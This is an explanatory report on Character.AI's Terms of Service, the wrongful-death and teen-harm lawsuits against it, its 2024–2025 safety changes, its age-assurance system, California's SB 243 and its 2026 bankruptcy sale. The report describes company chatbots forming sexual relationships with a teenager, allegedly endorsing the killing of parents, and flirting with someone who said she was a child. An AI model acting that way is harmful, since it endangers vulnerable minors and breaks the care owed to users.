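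The order lifting the stay covered only one child, and Mealey's reported no similar award for B.R. Her case would have been harder for both sides, because she was younger and below the minimum age, but someone had used her account after the lawsuit began. The settlements that Law360 reported in January 2026 came before any court had ruled on the $100 cap, the release or the one-year limit in A.F.'s case.

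When Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, sued the company, it instead asked the court in January 2025 to dismiss the case, arguing that the Characters' output was protected speech. Garcia (2025) included that motion with her Senate testimony. A defendant that asks a court to rule on the merits first may lose its right to arbitrate, so the motion put that right at some risk. It is unclear whether the company ever invoked the clause against Garcia or against the families who sued in Colorado and New York.

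## What changed in 2024 and 2025, and what did not

The company settled those cases in January 2026. In the fifteen months before that, it repeatedly changed how teenagers could use Character.AI but made only one known revision to the Terms.

| Date | Change | What it altered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Suicide-prevention pop-up and better detection of inappropriate content | Product |
| December 2024 | Separate language model for teenagers, and an end to chats in which the user breaks the rules | Product |
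| 27 August 2025 | New text of the Terms | Terms |
| 27 August 2025 | New text of the Privacy Policy | Another policy |
| 29 October 2025 | Age assurance announced, with a two-hour daily limit on open-ended chat for under-18s | Product |
| By 25 November 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s | Product |

### The Garcia suit and the first safety measures

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Terms.Law describes her case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. She alleged that her son had spent months in an emotional and sexual relationship with a Character named "Dany". In an interview quoted in CBS News' *AI company says its chatbots will change interactions with teen users*, she said he had been an honour student but withdrew from other people and gave up sports.

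The company offered its condolences on 23 October and pointed to a post about new safety features. According to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*, the service would show a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line when it detected certain keywords, and would get better at finding and removing inappropriate content.

The company also said that month that discussion of suicide violated its terms of service. Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots* reported in November that the Terms had last changed more than a year earlier, so the October announcement was at most a stricter reading of the existing text. The version that B.R. accepted in August 2024 must therefore have been in force since November 2023 or before.

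In mid-November the company published a second post, "The Next Chapter", in which it promised a separate model for under-18s, a revised disclaimer that chats aren't real, and a notice after an hour of chatting, but gave no firm dates. Harrison Dupré was sceptical because the October measures had achieved little. Even an urgent statement of suicidal intent seldom triggered the pop-up. A Character called "Your Uncle", whose profile described a sexual predator, had logged more than 80,000 conversations and was still online after Futurism reported it.

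### The second lawsuit and the teen model

A.F. and A.R. sued in Texas on 9 December 2024. According to RetailWire, they blamed the service for J.F.'s depression, self-harm, and estrangement from his family and church. They also alleged that a Character had called killing one's parents a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time.

Three days later the company announced that teenagers would get their own language model, separate from the one for adults. It had developed the model within the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). A spokesperson told CBS News that the teen model was "more conservative", and the company said the two models would differ most on romantic content.

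The company also said it would end the conversations of users who submitted content that violated the Terms or the Community Guidelines. This was a new way of enforcing rules that users had already accepted, and nothing in the announcement, as CBS News reported it, changed the Terms. The company justified the measure by saying that users often prompt the model to produce bad replies, but that reasoning does not address harmful replies to innocent messages.

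Users would now get a notice after an hour on the service, and adults could adjust this notice more freely than teenagers could. The company planned to release its first parental controls in early 2025. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, now links to the company's "parental insights" tools and to separate pages on teen safety and content moderation.

Users still reported their own ages. The spokesperson said the site had tools to stop people who failed the age check from trying again, but a child who gave an early enough birth date the first time would pass.

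### The Terms of 27 August 2025

On 21 May 2025, the judge in the Florida court ruled on the company's motion to dismiss Garcia's case and let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the Characters' output as protected speech, and she allowed product-liability claims based on the app's design. The company revised the Terms three months later, though nothing links the revision to the ruling. The new Terms kept the minimum age of 13.

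TechIssuesToday reported that Reddit users feared the company would pass their chats, including role-play about serial killers, to the police. Others objected to the use of their messages to train models and personalise advertising. Some users replied that chat services commonly hand over records in response to legal requests, and that this was different from reporting fiction to the police.

Most of these complaints were about personal data, which is covered by the Privacy Policy that carried the same date as the Terms. TechIssuesToday appears to have treated the two documents as one. Although the complaints are good evidence that users had noticed an update, they don't reliably show what changed in the Terms.

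A full comparison would need the exhibits that the company gave the Texas court. The lawsuits and press reports quote or describe only parts of the earlier text:

| Subject | Text in force in 2024 | Text of 27 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13 | 13, or 16 for the UK and European Economic Area |
| Licence for submitted content | Broad licence, as quoted from the December 2024 Terms | Much the same words |
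| Arbitration | JAMS, with a class action waiver and a small-claims exception | The same |
| Liability cap | $100, by A.F.'s account | $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater |
| Suicide and self-harm | Glorification forbidden by the Terms, according to Harrison Dupré | Glorification forbidden by the Guidelines |
| Release, one-year deadline and procedure for mass claims | Not established | All present |

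The clauses known from both periods are very similar. Even the difference on self-harm may not be real, because the Guidelines are part of the contract and a journalist could reasonably call them "terms". The company told the Texas court in March 2025 that the substance of its arbitration terms had not changed since launch. The surviving quotations are consistent with that claim, though the company had an interest in making it, because an unchanged clause would bind J.F. and B.R. whichever version each had accepted.

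The most significant change could be in the last row. If the company added the release, the deadline or the mass-claims procedure in August 2025, it made the contract considerably harsher for users. If all three were already in the contract, the revision may have changed little of importance.

### The end of open-ended chat for under-18s

Pressure on the company grew that autumn. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, Disney sent a letter demanding that the company remove Disney characters and alleging that some of the chatbots were sexually exploitative. By 1 October the company said it had removed them. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, was investigating how seven companies' chatbots affected children. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, also described a Bureau of Investigative Journalism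 investigation in which a Character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a reporter after she said she was a child.

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, and lower that limit over the following weeks. Teenagers could keep their accounts and use other features, and the company promised them new ways to make videos, stories and streams with Characters. It cited questions from regulators about what teenagers might encounter in chats.

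The families' lawyers differed in how strongly they praised the ban. Matthew Bergman said he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Meetali Jain called the ban a good first step but objected that the company had not changed the features that make people emotionally dependent on Characters, which affect adults too. She told Nolan that the company had also not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who already depended on Characters.

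Kathleen Farley of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, compared the ban to the age ratings that the film and video-game industries set for themselves. Like those ratings, the ban was voluntary. The company could impose it without amending the Terms, and the Terms do not require the company to keep it.

### How age assurance works

The ban depends on knowing who is under 18. The company's new system combines in-house software with outside services. The in-house software estimates a user's age from login information, activity on the platform and signals from third parties, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). The company expected that most people would not have to submit anything further.

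The best-known outside service is Persona, an identity-verification firm that Discord also uses, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Çelebi's *Character.AI is closing the door on under-18 users* (2025) reports that the company may use facial recognition if the first checks don't settle a user's age. Some users may have to send Persona a government ID. PiunikaWeb reported that Persona would delete the ID after a week and that Character.AI would never have direct access to it.

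If an age check wrongly classifies an adult as a minor, the adult loses open-ended chat until they prove their age, so Character.AI will hear about the error. If it classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the teenager has no reason to complain, so the company can easily underestimate how many minors it misses. Garcia told Bloomberg Government that the company's plan was "meaningless without transparency" about how the checks would work.

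The Kentucky Attorney General went further in his suit of 8 January 2026, alleging that children could still easily reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date or using other workarounds, and that in practice the restriction applied only to people who reported being under 18. This conflicts with the company's statement that its system looks beyond the stated birth date. The paragraph containing the allegation describes no tests and gives no failure rate, so it doesn't show how often children get through.

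Both versions could be partly right. Software that estimates age from activity has little data on a new account, so a child who enters a false birth date might get access at first, even if the system later identified the account as a child's. That would still be a serious gap, since the child could then open another account.

Kentucky's complaint also alleges that Stories, a feature available to under-18s after the ban, lets them set up scenarios between Characters that depict explicit relationships and violence. If so, the ban ended one form of interaction without removing the kind of content that had led to the lawsuits.

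### The Terms after the ban

None of these changes appeared in the Terms. When Terms.Law reviewed the Terms on 8 July 2026, more than seven months after the ban took effect, they still allowed users aged 13 and over and did not mention the end of open-ended chat. A 14-year-old in Ohio could accept the arbitration clause, the release and the $100 cap to use a service that no longer offered its main feature to users that age.

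The mismatch also means that a 16-year-old who uses a false birth date to get into open-ended chat breaches the requirement to give accurate information, but not the minimum-age rule. Because the ban is not in the Terms, the company can change it easily. A new owner could presumably restore open-ended chat for 16-year-olds without giving the 30 days' notice required for a material change to the contract.

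ConductAtlas' *Version history* (2026) has 20 entries for June and July 2026 alone. Many begin by stating that Character.AI updated its Terms, but their details describe other changes, so they don't show a later revision. One entry records the correction of "comde" to "comedy". Others concern labels for "Lorebooks", a feature for giving Characters background information, or prices in the app's virtual currency.

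The confusion comes from the tracker's 16 June capture, which contained website code instead of the contract. Most later entries compare one batch of code or interface text with another. An entry for 1 July records the removal of statements about how often subscriptions renew, but these probably came from the app's screens too, since the entry lists them with messages about advertising breaks and Lorebooks. The August 2025 Terms were still in place at ConductAtlas's last capture.

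### Settlements and California's new law

A court filing on 7 January 2026, the day before Kentucky sued, disclosed that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. Terms.Law reports that the parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement and that related cases in New York, Colorado and Texas also settled. The terms were not public, and a settlement is not an admission of liability. Lawyers for the families and the company declined to comment to Fortune (2026).

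California meanwhile imposed duties that the Terms could not remove. Its companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first state law of its kind, according to Terms.Law. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI and publish their procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm. For users they know to be minors, they must also give a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content.

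The company was already doing some of this. It had long displayed disclaimers on its chats, and the hourly notice it announced in December 2024 was more frequent than the law requires. The larger change was that users could now sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. That minimum is ten times the liability cap for free accounts. The company could still ask an arbitrator to hear such a claim, but it would struggle to apply the cap, because California law voids contracts that excuse a party from its own violations of law.

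Age assurance also exposes the company to more legal duties, because some apply only to users it knows are minors. Once its software classifies an account as a child's, the company can hardly deny that it knows.

### The bankruptcy and the sale

The company's October 2026 bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against it, but federal law generally lets a state continue a case to enforce its consumer-protection laws. Kentucky could therefore still seek a ruling, although it could not collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process.

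The winning bid is a small fraction of the $2.7 billion that Google paid the company in August 2024, according to Harrison Dupré. That payment accompanied a wider deal, so the two figures don't measure the same thing, but the company has clearly lost most of its value.

The sale matters to former users as well as current ones, because a buyer under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code usually takes the business free of most earlier claims. A person injured in 2025 would then have to join the other creditors in seeking payment from whatever the bankrupt company has left. How far that applies here will depend on the terms of the court's order. State attorneys general have sought conditions on child safety and user data.

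The sale excludes the accounts and chats of users under 18, so the company has to identify minors by their recorded or estimated ages. If a child gave a false birth date and was not caught by the age checks, the child's chats would presumably go to the buyer.
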